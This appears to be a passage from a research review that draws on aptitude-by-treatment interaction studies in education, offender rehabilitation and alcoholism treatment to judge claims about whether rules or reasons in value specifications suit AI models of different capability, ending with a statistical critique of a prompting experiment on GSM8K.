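By 1975 Cronbach had lost faith in the programme he had started. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, he compared studying interactions to entering a hall of mirrors. The effect of a teaching method might depend on the student's ability, but that dependence might differ between anxious and relaxed students, and this difference might hold only with one teacher or in one decade. Shavelson quotes his conclusion that "we cannot store up generalizations and constructs for ultimate assembly into a network".

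The number of possible interactions grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors with two levels each, such as method, ability, anxiety, subject and teacher, make 32 combinations, with 10 possible interactions between two factors and 16 more among three or more. A study with 20 students in each combination would need 640 students and would still cover only two subjects and two teachers. For language models, the factors might be the form of the specification, the model's size, its family, the kind of norm and the stakes. Researchers can at least test all 32 combinations on models at low cost, which they could never do with schoolchildren.

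Cronbach came to think that social scientists should describe the facts of their own time rather than hope for lasting laws. Shavelson, who worked with him, writes that he disagrees with this, or is afraid to believe it. Snow's review was more practical, recommending that some researchers test the few most plausible interactions in large, long studies in real schools, and that others study in the laboratory the mental processes involved.

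### Learning styles

Many teachers have heard that some students are visual learners, others auditory and others kinaesthetic (they learn by moving and touching), and that each type should get matching lessons. In 2008, the psychologists Harold Pashler, Mark McDaniel, Doug Rohrer and Robert Bjork described the evidence needed to support this idea in *Learning Styles: Concepts and Evidence*. Researchers must sort learners by style, randomly assign each group's members to one of two teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The results support matching only if the method that works best for one group is not the best for another.

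The last condition requires a crossover, which rules out many results that sound encouraging, such as a finding that diagrams help everyone but help visual learners most.

Pashler and colleagues found that very few studies in the enormous literature on learning styles had used a design that could test the theory, and several of those contradicted it. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, calls the theory "thoroughly debunked". But the review found a lack of evidence, which doesn't prove that learning styles never matter. People have preferences about how they are taught, but a preference for pictures doesn't show that someone learns more from them. Similarly, a model's stated preference for explanations wouldn't show that it behaves better when it gets them.

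### The expertise reversal effect

One interaction, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect, has held up much better. Guidance that helps beginners in a subject can hold back people who already know it. Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues, in *Beyond linear regression* (2025), describe it as perhaps the only interaction in this field that tends to generalise across subjects, age groups and types of outcome.

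Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the expertise reversal effect by the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Experts get around the limit because organised knowledge in long-term memory lets them treat a complicated pattern as one unit. Beginners lack this knowledge, so without guidance they search by trial and error, which uses up the capacity they need for learning. Guidance takes the place of the missing knowledge. Experts given the same guidance have to compare it with what they already know, and this extra work interferes with a task they could have done fluently.

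In an experiment that Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams, some with explanations written into them and others with no text. Beginners learned best from the diagrams with explanations. After intensive training, this advantage shrank, and after still more training the plain diagrams worked better and trainees rated them as easier to process. Because the study followed the same people from novice to expert, pre-existing differences between novices and experts are unlikely to explain the reversal.

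Kalyuga's review lists effect sizes from dozens of comparisons, some of which appear below. An effect size here is the difference between two methods' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the more guided or more fully explained method worked better.

| Comparison | Novices | Experts | Number of novices and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams with explanations or alone (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 | 17 and 30 |
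| Worked examples or problem-solving in coordinate geometry | 1.20 | −0.36 | 21 and 21 |
| Worked examples or problem-solving in programming relay circuits | 0.90 | 0.23 | 24 and 24 |
| Gas simulation with added pictures or with symbols only | 1.60 | −1.39 | 64 and 63 |
| Worked example before or after the practice problem, in circuit analysis | 0.33 | −0.37 | 62 and 60 |

Most of the groups in the review had fewer than 50 people, and the results varied a lot even between studies of similar size. In the relay-circuit programming study, guidance still helped the experts slightly, so there was no crossover. Kalyuga also ordered the two methods in each study so that the novices' result was positive. This inflates the novice figures, because a chance difference in either direction counts as a benefit, but it can't explain why the experts' figures are so often negative.

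According to Learning and the Brain, a newer and larger meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod in 2025, found a similar pattern. It combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with strong support, by 0.505 standard deviations, and learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with weak support, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with strong support would outperform about 69% of novices with weak support, and the average expert with weak support would outperform about 67% of experts with strong support. The reversal was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies covered primary schools.

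These figures are the best evidence for a crossover in how people learn, but they only partly support a similar crossover in AI models.

In this research, an expert is someone who knows the task at hand. Kalyuga remarks that even preschool children can be experts at paper-folding. A model's capability isn't tied to one task. A large model may know little about a company's unusual confidentiality policy, while a small one may have trained on thousands of examples of it. If the effect carried over to models, the large model would need more guidance on that policy, despite being more capable.

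People can also cite the expertise reversal effect for either side of the argument about rules and reasons, because it isn't obvious which of the two corresponds to guidance. A rule resembles a worked example, since both show the reader exactly what to do. If rules are the guidance, experts should do better with general principles. But in the wiring experiment, the guidance was explanation. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a similar experiment in which line-by-line translations and interpretations of scenes from Shakespeare helped beginners, but Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. If reasons are like these explanations, strong models should do better with bare rules, because they can supply the reasons themselves.

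The results also depend on the kind of test. In a 1996 study included in Kalyuga's review, McNamara and colleagues added explanations to a science text. Readers who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller text on every kind of question. Knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser text on questions that required inference or problem-solving, but better with the fuller text on questions about information stated in the text. Harder material can also remove the reversal. In the gas simulation, the reversal appeared only when students had to consider two quantities at a time. With three, the pictures helped both groups.

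Finally, students learn with guidance and then take a test without it. This resembles training a model more than prompting one, because a model with a rule in its prompt still has the rule when it answers. Some researchers say prompting results resemble expertise reversal, but a language model doesn't have a person's working memory, so a similar pattern may have a different cause.

### Structure for weaker learners

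A more modest claim than expertise reversal is that structured teaching helps weaker students more than strong ones, whether or not it harms the strong ones. The 2025 meta-analysis supports this for students who know little about the subject. The evidence is more mixed for students with low general ability.

Edelsbrunner and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 593 fifth- and sixth-graders from 38 classes. Half of each class received explicit lessons on how to design a fair experiment by changing one thing at a time, with demonstrations, guided practice and then independent practice. The other half explored the material for themselves. In a standard regression, the explicit lessons helped students with higher reasoning ability more, the opposite of the older pattern. One reason could be that the control group was never explicitly taught the strategy, so the lessons gave able students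 something new to learn from.

Seven randomised trials of reading and mathematics programmes for young children, published together in a special issue in 2019, also had conflicting results. Preacher and Sterba (2019) review them in *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions*. In two of the trials, children with low initial scores gained the most. In another, children who already had larger vocabularies gained the most, so the programme widened the gap. In a fourth, the teaching helped children at all levels, with no sign of an interaction.

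Students who start with more knowledge don't reliably learn more or less than others. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues combined 8,776 effect sizes in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* and found that the correlation between prior knowledge and later gains was close to zero on average but varied widely. Teaching methods might explain some of this variation, but so might differences in subjects, tests or students.

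### Too few participants

Many interactions probably failed to replicate because the original studies were too small. Suppose an experiment has N participants, half of whom get each of two methods, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 scores each. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

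√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

For the interaction, the researchers also divide participants into equal groups of low and high ability. They calculate the effect of the method in each group and subtract one from the other. That involves four averages of N/4 scores each, so the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many participants, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs a sample four times the size. An interaction half as large as the main effect needs four times as many participants again, or 16 times as many in total. For an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of half a standard deviation, a study needs about 125 people. For an interaction of a quarter of a standard deviation, it needs about 2,000.

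Cronbach and Snow recommended about 100 learners per treatment. By the same formula, a study with two treatments of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The studies in the 2025 meta-analysis averaged about 100 participants across all groups combined.

Crossovers are easier to detect than this suggests, because the sizes of two opposite effects add together. With the averages from the meta-analysis, the interaction is 0.505 + 0.428 = 0.93 standard deviations, which about 145 people would be enough to detect. That may be one reason why expertise reversal replicated when subtler interactions did not. But a significant interaction doesn't prove a crossover. To show that guidance harms experts, rather than just helping them less, researchers need about 170 experts.

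Small studies that find a significant interaction also tend to overestimate its size. In a study of 100 people, the standard error of an interaction is 0.4 standard deviations, so only estimates above about 0.78 are statistically significant. If the true interaction is 0.25, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least three times too large. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish mostly overestimates, and a second study of the same size will usually find no significant interaction.

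A small study that finds no interaction is weak evidence that none exists. Preacher and Sterba note that researchers often choose a sample size for the main effect, test for interactions afterwards, and conclude from a null result that a programme worked equally well for everyone. They recommend equivalence testing, in which the researcher decides in advance how large an interaction would have to be to matter, then checks whether the data rule out one that large. Showing that one form of specification is best for all models would require this kind of evidence.

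### Classrooms and model families

In 1941 G. Lester Anderson reported that drill in arithmetic worked best for students of high ability and that teaching the meaning of the operations worked best for students of low ability. Drill is rather like a list of rules and meaning is rather like reasons, so this would be the reverse of what many people expect in AI models, which is that rules suit less capable models and reasons suit more capable ones. Cronbach and Webb reanalysed the data in 1975. Students had been taught in whole classes, and some classes were abler than others. When Cronbach and Webb compared students with their own classmates, the interaction between teaching method and ability was no longer significant. There were too few classes to estimate reliably whether the method interacted with the average ability of a class. Preacher and Sterba conclude that Anderson's finding was probably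 an illusion.

Comparing models from different families could cause the same mistake, since a difference in training can look like an effect of capability. Collecting more answers from the same models doesn't help, because ten thousand answers from each of two models measure those two very precisely but still leave a sample of only two models.

### Ceilings, curves and measures

Six of the seven trials restricted which children could take part, usually to those with low scores. One, for example, took only children who scored below the 40th percentile in mathematics. This makes sense for a programme meant to help such children, but it makes interactions with ability harder to detect because ability varies little among the participants.

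The range of ability among the students in a study can also determine which interaction researchers see. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, like the one Ho and colleagues used for AI benchmarks, because nobody can score below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a teaching method raises every student's underlying skill by one unit on the scale of such a curve. It might raise a weak student's score from 2% to 5%, a middling student's from 38% to 62% and a strong student's from 95% to 98%. Researchers who studied only weak and middling students would conclude that abler students benefit more, while those who studied only middling and strong students would conclude the opposite. Because the method never harms anyone, this distortion can create an interaction but not a crossover.

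Ceiling effects can also hide real differences. *Real-World Impact and Educational Effectiveness of an AI-Powered Medical History-Taking System* (2026) studied medical students who practised interviewing patients with an AI tool. Nearly all of them passed, so pass rates couldn't show whether heavy use helped some students more than others. On measures of excellence, the stronger students seemed to benefit more. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because the analysis was exploratory and students had chosen how much to practise.

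Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the choice of measure, as Rohrer and Arslan's mentoring example showed. If adding reasons cuts violations from 40% to 20% in a weak model and from 4% to 2% in a strong one, there is a large interaction in percentage points but none in ratios, because both rates halve. The odds of a violation (violations divided by non-violations) fall somewhat more in the weak model, by 63% compared with 51% in the strong one.

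Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, trace the warning about such interactions to Geoffrey Loftus, who called them uninterpretable in 1978. A study that reports only that reasons helped weak models more than strong ones may well have found such an interaction.

### Searching for subgroups

Researchers can also find interactions by chance if they test for enough of them. If a study tests 20 interactions and none of them exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. A report that mentions only the significant result will look convincing. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, argue that a hypothesis formed after inspecting the data is still untested, however sensible it sounds. They were writing about psychotherapy, where the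 search for matching effects had similar problems.

Predictions made in advance often turn out to be wrong. *Not just words!* (2021) registered predictions about which students would benefit most from an encouraging message before their exams, then randomly assigned students to receive it. Most of the predictions failed. Of the eight that involved test anxiety or self-confidence, three held up, and none of those three was about grades. If the researchers had not registered their predictions, they could have reported only those three.

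Researchers are most tempted to assume that a treatment works for certain people when its average results are disappointing. Smith and Sechrest use the psychologist Robyn Dawes's phrase "arguing from a vacuum" for the belief that if one explanation fails, another must be true. For example, when therapists' experience turned out not to affect results, some researchers assumed that it must matter for certain patients.

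Something similar may have happened with growth mindset programmes, which teach students that they can develop their intelligence. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* (2023) describes how proponents moved from claiming large overall gains to claiming gains for particular groups, such as students at risk of failing. Proponents also argue that many failed replications in psychology come from ignoring such differences. They could be right, since an effect that exists only in some groups will appear in some samples and not in others. But supporters of any claim could explain away any failed replication this way unless they say beforehand which groups will benefit.

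AI researchers can search even more freely for an effect, because they can easily try many models, prompts and scoring methods. Even if giving models reasons doesn't improve their behaviour on average, a researcher can nearly always find a pair of models in which reasons seem to help the stronger one.

### Tests for a claimed interaction

The history of ATI research suggests some tests for any claim that the best form of specification depends on capability:

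1. The researchers chose the measure of capability and predicted the direction of the interaction before they saw the results.
2. Weak and strong models received both forms of the same norm and took the same test. At least three levels of capability are necessary to show whether the relation is curved.
3. If the claim is that the best form changes, each form clearly wins at some level of capability. It isn't enough for the advantage of one form to shrink.
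4. The interaction appears in percentage points, ratios and odds alike, and no important comparison involves scores close to 0% or 100%.
5. The pattern appears within model families as well as between them, and in more than a handful of models.
6. The sample was large enough to detect an interaction rather than just a main effect. If the researchers report no interaction, their data exclude one large enough to matter.
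7. Other researchers found the same pattern with different models and different norms.

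## Research on matching rehabilitation and therapy to the person

Psychologists who work with offenders and therapists who treat alcoholism have also tried to match their methods to the person. Unlike teachers, they judged success by outcomes such as reoffending and drinking. One trial had 1,726 participants and tested predictions set in advance, a combination that was rare in classroom research.

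### A main effect and an interaction under one name

The risk-need-responsivity model is one of the most widely used approaches to rehabilitating offenders. The Canadian psychologists Don Andrews, James Bonta and Robert Hoge published it in 1990. *Reconsidering the Responsivity Principle* (Bourgon and Bonta, 2014) describes its three core principles. Under the risk principle, people who are more likely to reoffend get more treatment. Under the need principle, treatment targets things that contribute to crime and can change, such as drug use or attitudes that excuse crime, rather than low self-esteem. The responsivity principle concerns the method of treatment.

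The risk principle matches only the amount of treatment to the person. A meta-analysis of over 200 studies found an average effect of 0.10 for higher-risk offenders and 0.03 for lower-risk ones. Treatment helped both groups slightly, so this is an interaction without a crossover. The case for giving lower-risk offenders less treatment is that treating them takes resources and achieves little.

The responsivity principle has two parts. General responsivity is the claim that cognitive-behavioural and social learning methods work best for nearly everyone, which would be a main effect. These methods teach people to notice the thoughts that get them into trouble and to practise other responses, for example in role play. Specific responsivity is the claim that staff should adapt the method to the individual's abilities, motivation, learning style, sex or culture, which implies an interaction between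 method and person.

In a foreword to Bonta's *The Risk-Need-Responsivity model* (2023), the probation inspectorate for England and Wales writes that "a multitude of studies and meta-analyses" support the model. Most of those on responsivity are about its general half. In *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model* (2024), Fazel, Hurton and colleagues found 15 meta-analyses of general responsivity. Five were independent of the model's developers and did not share samples. Together, these five gave an odds ratio of 1.4 in favour of the recommended methods. At that ratio, if 40% of untreated offenders would reoffend, about 32% of treated offenders would.

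Fazel and colleagues rated more than half of the 15 meta-analyses as low quality and concluded that nobody should introduce the model in new places without better evidence. McGuire, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Significantly off target*, rejected that conclusion. They cite a review of 58 studies with an odds ratio of 1.53, in which the 19 randomised experiments gave much the same result as the rest. However, among 77 studies of programmes that used the recommended methods, Bourgon and Bonta found that 93.5% also followed the need principle, so some of the effect attributed to the methods may come from the choice of what to treat.

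For specific responsivity, Fazel and colleagues found only four meta-analyses, which reported nine outcomes. Five were about which traits go with dropping out of a programme, three were about whether adapted programmes reduce reoffending, and one was about whether programmes that follow the principle do. McGuire and colleagues count these as nine meta-analyses and call the evidence "robust" because none showed a null effect.

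Even if a trait predicts who drops out of a programme, that is not evidence for matching people to different programmes by that trait. Suppose 40% of prisoners with little schooling drop out of one programme, compared with 20% of the others. In a second programme, those rates might be 30% and 10%, so both groups should take the second one. Cronbach made the same point about aptitude tests.

### Tests of specific responsivity

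Most direct tests of specific responsivity have this weakness. Hubbard (2007), in *Getting the Most Out of Correctional Treatment*, followed 344 men and 102 women in cognitive-behavioural treatment and looked for characteristics that affected how they did. Neither intelligence nor self-esteem made an apparent difference. Sex was unrelated to finishing the programme, but men were more likely to be arrested and imprisoned afterwards, even after allowing for risk level, depression and any history of sexual abuse. Men reoffend more than women in general, so this doesn't show that the programme suited women better.

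Of these findings, the one on intelligence is the closest to a test of capability. It suggests that intelligence mattered little within one structured kind of treatment, but it doesn't show whether less intelligent offenders would have done better with a simpler treatment.

In *Validating Responsivity Assessments for Correctional Populations*, Duwe and Clark (2024) studied 2,095 people in Minnesota's prisons. The prisoners answered questions about childhood trauma, religion, motivation and learning style, and the researchers added mental health records. They tracked participation in classes, work and programmes for an average of 423 days. Staff did not use the answers to match prisoners to programmes. Prisoners with more mental health problems or more childhood trauma completed fewer programmes. More motivated prisoners spent more days in work or programmes, but only about three more for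 each point on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with an average of 343 days.

Learning style hardly mattered in Duwe and Clark's study. Their tables make 20 comparisons, covering four styles and five outcomes. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one on average. They suggest reconsidering the assumption, common since the model appeared, that learning style affects how offenders respond. Their results on religion are hard to use because they write that prisoners who were more religious took more classes, but their table shows the opposite.

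The Correctional Service of Canada tries to match programmes to ability. Some of its men's prisons offer an adapted programme for people with learning disabilities, brain injuries or mental illness, which breaks complex material into parts and introduces it more slowly. *Qualitative Examination of Specific Responsivity Factors of Correctional Program Participants* (Sheahan, Tanga and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the files of 77 offenders with such difficulties, some in adapted programmes and some in ordinary ones. In most cases staff had made some adjustment, such as simplifying a concept, and in most cases the files described it as effective, but those judgements came largely from the staff who had made the adjustments. The researchers did not measure reoffending. They also had no comparison group of more able offenders who received the simplified material, so the study cannot show whether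 simplification suits weaker learners in particular or is better teaching for everyone.

Higley, Lloyd and Serin (2019), in *Age and Motivation Can Be Specific Responsivity Features*, did look for interactions, but between one trait and another. They examined whether a high-risk criminal history predicted poor results less strongly among older or more motivated men. Among 2,417 men in six types of programme, they found this pattern in 5 of 24 statistical models, more than the one or two that chance would usually produce. But the results varied between programmes, and the researchers were unsure whether the pattern meant anything. Even a consistent pattern wouldn't help in choosing a programme for a young man with little motivation.

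Comparisons between programmes come closer to testing the principle. *A Critical Evaluation of the Risk, Need, and Responsivity Principles* (Bijlsma, Assink and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 studies of family programmes for young offenders. Programmes that followed the responsivity principle had somewhat larger effects than others, but the difference was not significant, and the same was true of the risk and need principles. Programmes that took account of a young person's age and cultural background worked significantly better, but they may also have differed from the others in many other ways. The researchers attribute the lack of convincing evidence to the design of the original studies.

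Even a randomised trial can leave open whether matching the method to the person helped. Bourgon and Bonta discuss a trial in which Messina and colleagues randomly assigned 115 women to either a programme designed for women or a standard one. The women's programme had better results for drug use and reimprisonment. But it also dealt with more of the problems that lead to crime, such as family conflict and criminal friends, so the two programmes differed in content as well as method. The trial also included no men, who might have benefited from the new programme just as much.

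### Almost any trait can count

Higley and colleagues repeat the psychologist Devon Polaschek's 2012 criticism that specific responsivity is a "kitchen sink" category, into which researchers could put any trait that might be relevant. The examples Sheahan and colleagues give are consistent with this. They include mental illness, learning disabilities, sex, culture, language, motivation, shyness, grief, low self-esteem and poor concentration. A hypothesis this broad is hard to refute, because when one trait fails, researchers can always try another.

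Bourgon and Bonta accept part of the criticism. They call the original account of responsivity vague and say that researchers have paid too much attention to clients' traits and too little to what therapists do. They also argue that researchers have measured the wrong thing. In their view, a responsive programme should first increase engagement and learning, which researchers can measure through attendance, homework and the use of new skills in role play. Reoffending should fall only if what the person learns is relevant to crime. They propose comparing two programmes that treat similar people for the same problems and differ only in how staff teach.

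That would test teaching methods better than most of the studies above, but it wouldn't test matching unless it also compared different kinds of people, because one programme might be more engaging for everyone. Bourgon and Bonta's main example is motivational interviewing, a collaborative style of conversation that aims to strengthen a person's own commitment to change. They recommend collaboration as a general guideline, so their defence of specific responsivity comes close to describing another main effect, a benefit for people in general.

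Researchers studying AI models would also need to choose their outcome measures carefully. Attendance and homework come before the change that a prison programme is meant to produce, and a model's ability to explain its principles similarly comes before good behaviour. A model could explain the reasons for confidentiality perfectly and still give away a client's secrets.

### Project MATCH

Therapists who treated alcoholism in the 1980s had good reason to believe in matching patients to treatments. According to the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism's *Patient-Treatment Matching* (1997), more than 30 studies had looked for such matches, and some had found them. In one, patients with more psychiatric problems relapsed less after training in coping skills than after interactional therapy, which focuses on relationships. The difference remained 18 months after treatment ended.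 Patients with cognitive impairment did better with interactional therapy, which the researchers had not expected.

The institute started Project MATCH in 1989 to test such ideas on a large scale. *Project MATCH (Matching Alcoholism Treatment to Client Heterogeneity)* (1993) describes the plan to test hypotheses set in advance. The researchers recruited 952 outpatients and 774 aftercare patients, who had just finished more intensive treatment, and randomly assigned each person to one of three individual therapies. Twelve-step facilitation encouraged patients to join Alcoholics Anonymous and work through its first steps. Cognitive-behavioural therapy taught skills such as refusing a drink and coping with urges. Both took 12 sessions. Motivational enhancement therapy took only four, in which patients considered what alcohol was doing to their lives and made their own plan to stop.

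The contrast between cognitive-behavioural therapy and motivational enhancement is a little like that between rules and reasons. Cognitive-behavioural therapy gave patients specific techniques, while motivational enhancement left them to work out what to do from their own reasons.

Project MATCH's first analysis tested 16 predicted matches between patient traits and treatments, and the data supported one. The ten traits tested included cognitive impairment and conceptual level (roughly, how abstractly a person thinks), but neither produced the predicted match. A summary in *Comments on Project MATCH* (1999) reports that a second set of hypotheses and a three-year follow-up of the outpatients added a few more supported matches.

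| Trait | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no psychological problems | Outpatients | Abstinent on 87% of days with twelve-step facilitation and 73% with cognitive-behavioural therapy in the sixth month; 83% and 80% by the end of the year |
| High anger | Outpatients | Better with motivational enhancement than with cognitive-behavioural therapy |
| Alcohol dependence | Aftercare | High dependence: better with twelve-step facilitation. Low dependence: better with cognitive-behavioural therapy |
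| Friends and family who support drinking | Outpatients, after three years | Abstinent on 83% of days with twelve-step facilitation and 66% with motivational enhancement |

Alcohol dependence is the only measure for which the summary reports that one treatment was better at one end of the scale and another at the other end. The researchers had expected the treatments to differ among patients with more serious psychological problems, but they didn't. In three quarters of the predicted matches, the researchers expected certain patients to respond differently, and usually worse, to the short motivational treatment. None of those predictions came true in the year after treatment, and even patients with severe alcohol problems did about as well with four sessions as with 12.

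The treatments barely differed on average either. Patients went from drinking on about 25 days a month to fewer than six. Cutler and Fishbain (2005), in *Are alcoholism treatments effective?*, describe "essentially no patient-treatment matches" and nearly identical outcomes from three very different treatments. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show whether all three worked equally well or whether most patients would have improved anyway. For the same reason, an experiment on the form of a value specification needs some models that receive no specification.

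Frederick Glaser, in one of the *Comments on Project MATCH*, objected that a study of matching isn't persuasive if nobody in it was deliberately matched to a treatment. Random assignment is still the best way to find out whether a particular trait matters. But a good clinician might consider many traits together, and the trial didn't test that.

The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 635 outpatients across any two treatments, it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.44 standard deviations if the patients were split into two equal groups. It would almost certainly have detected an interaction as large as the expertise reversal effect (0.93 standard deviations).

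### What carries over to AI models

Suppose someone claims that mid-sized models behave most honestly when developers give them an identity, and that larger ones need reasons. The research on people suggests giving a fine-grained claim like this a low prior, which is the probability we assign to it before seeing any data. The first predictions in Project MATCH were reasonable, and many had earlier studies behind them, but only one in 16 held up. If one in 16 such claims is true, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real match and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability that a positive result is correct is

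(1/16 × 0.8) / (1/16 × 0.8 + 15/16 × 0.05) ≈ 0.52.

So a positive result would be wrong almost half the time. If the claim had been as likely to be true as false beforehand, the same result would be wrong 6% of the time.

The broader claim that weak models need more guidance than strong ones deserves a higher prior, perhaps near even odds. Expertise reversal has replicated across many subjects, and the strongest interactions in Cronbach and Snow's review involved general ability. The research on offenders and patients adds little support, since Hubbard found no effect of intelligence and Project MATCH found no benefit from matching treatment to cognitive impairment. It is also unclear whether guidance corresponds more closely to rules or to explanations. Project MATCH also makes it more plausible that all three forms of specification work about equally well.

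These priors come from people, and models differ from people in ways that matter here, including that researchers can copy them. Each patient in Project MATCH received one treatment, so the researchers couldn't observe how the same patient would have done with another. They had to infer matches from differences between groups, which takes a lot of patients. With a model, researchers can give one copy the rules and an identical copy the reasons, then test both on the same 10,000 cases. This measures the effect of the form on that model very precisely, so a developer who wants to know what suits a particular model can test it instead of relying on a prior. Training experiments can also start from identical copies, but each run costs far more, so researchers can't repeat them as often.

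Models also differ in ability far more than the people in these studies did. Nearly all the patients could follow a conversation and remember a simple plan, while the smallest language models often lose track of an instruction within a few paragraphs. If the advantage of reasons over rules grew by 0.1 standard deviations with each step up some scale of ability, the interaction between two groups of patients two steps apart would be 0.2 standard deviations, which Project MATCH would probably have missed. Between two models ten steps apart, it would be 1 standard deviation. Null results from people are therefore weak evidence that models of very different ability will respond alike.

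However, some of the interactions that appear over such a wide range may be of little use. McGuire and colleagues give the example of an otherwise good programme that falls short with people who can't read well because it uses written exercises and workbooks. Similarly, a tiny model might fail to use reasoned principles because it can't understand them. That would be a real interaction, but it wouldn't help a developer choose how to specify values to models that can all understand such principles.

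Findings are harder to generalise across AI models than across patients. The usual standard errors assume that the cases studied are a sample representing a larger population, as patients in a trial do, but models are not sampled this way. A fairly small number of companies build them, often from overlapping data, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. Results from 20 models may therefore provide much less information than 20 independent observations, and next year's models may respond differently because their developers changed the training.

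A therapist has to take most of a patient's abilities as given and fit the method to them, but an AI developer can also train the model to respond to whichever form of specification the developer prefers.

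## Experiments with rules and constraints in prompts

Most experiments so far on rules in prompts concern arithmetic, puzzles or formatting rather than values, and few compare rules with anything else.

### The Prompting Inversion

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, makes the clearest claim of a crossover. He gave three OpenAI models word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, with three different prompts. One contained only the problem. Another added a request to think step by step. The rules prompt began "You are a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and set four rules:

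1. Use only the numbers and relationships in the problem.
2. Don't use common sense or outside knowledge.
3. Show every step of the calculation.
4. Label the final answer.

| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

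Khan expected the rules' advantage to last or grow in gpt-5. When it disappeared on the first 100 problems, he ran the whole benchmark, and the rules did worse than the step-by-step prompt. He calls this reversal the Prompting Inversion.

Khan's explanation is that the rules stop a middling model from bringing in irrelevant knowledge but make a strong one read the problem too literally. In one problem, Suzy's iPhone is one year old, Ben's is "two times older" and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. Most people would say that Ben's phone is two years old and Brandon's is eight, and gpt-5 gave that answer with the step-by-step prompt. With the rules, it took "two times older" to mean one year plus two more, so it got three years for Ben's phone and 12 for Brandon's. (Reading both phrases that way would give 15 for Brandon's.) Khan compares this to human experts who do worse when they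 have to follow explicit steps, much like the expertise reversal effect.

### Testing the crossover

A crossover requires the rules to beat the step-by-step prompt on gpt-4o and lose to it on gpt-5. If two prompts have success rates p₁ and p₂ on n problems each, and we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The gap divided by its standard error is z, and the gap is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96.

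| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus step by step, gpt-4o | +4.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Rules minus step by step, gpt-5, all 1,317 problems | −2.4 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Difference between those two gaps | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| The same difference, using only gpt-5's first 100 problems | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The rules were clearly worse than the step-by-step prompt for gpt-5, but their advantage for gpt-4o could easily be chance. The difference in the rules' effect between the two models is borderline significant. It falls just short of significance (z = 1.9) if we measure it in log odds instead of percentage points, and further short if we compare both models on samples of 100.

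Each model got the same problems with every prompt, so a paired test would be more appropriate. The gpt-4o difference would still not be statistically significant. At best, the model solved four problems with the rules that it missed with the step-by-step prompt, and missed none that it solved with the step-by-step prompt. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. The gpt-5 difference is significant even on the least favourable assumption, that the model never failed the same problem with both prompts (z = 2.75).

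If the true success rates on gpt-4o are 97% and 93%, an experiment would need about 460 problems per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The benchmark has more than enough problems, but Khan ran the full set only on gpt-5. The first 100 problems also seem to have been easier than average, since gpt-5 scored two to three points higher on them with every prompt.

One of his gpt-4o examples is also doubtful, because the problem contradicts itself. Each term in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 is supposed to be the previous one plus its position, which would make the next term 18. But the listed numbers don't follow that rule. They rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next term should be 17. The step-by-step prompt produced 17, and Khan counts this as an error that the rules prevented. There were only seven errors under one prompt and three under the other, so a single bad problem affects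 the comparison.

### A constant cost and a shrinking benefit

Even if the crossover is real, it may not be because the stronger model is more literal. Khan sorted the errors on the 100 problems by type. With the rules, gpt-4o made two errors by reading too rigidly and gpt-5 made three, which is hardly a difference. The models differed more in the errors that rules could prevent. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o made five errors by misreading the problem or using irrelevant knowledge, and gpt-5 made none.

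These counts suggest a simpler account, in which rules do a little harm at every level of capability and help less as models improve. Once the harm outweighs the help, the prompt without rules works better. On its own, the argument that rules substitute for inference explains only why their advantage should fade, and the added harm would explain why it reverses. About ten errors are too few to settle which account is right.

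On the full benchmark, gpt-5 got 1,238 problems right with the rules and the same number with the bare question. It did better when it was simply asked for steps. The rules also asked for steps, so some other part of that prompt must have cancelled the benefit.

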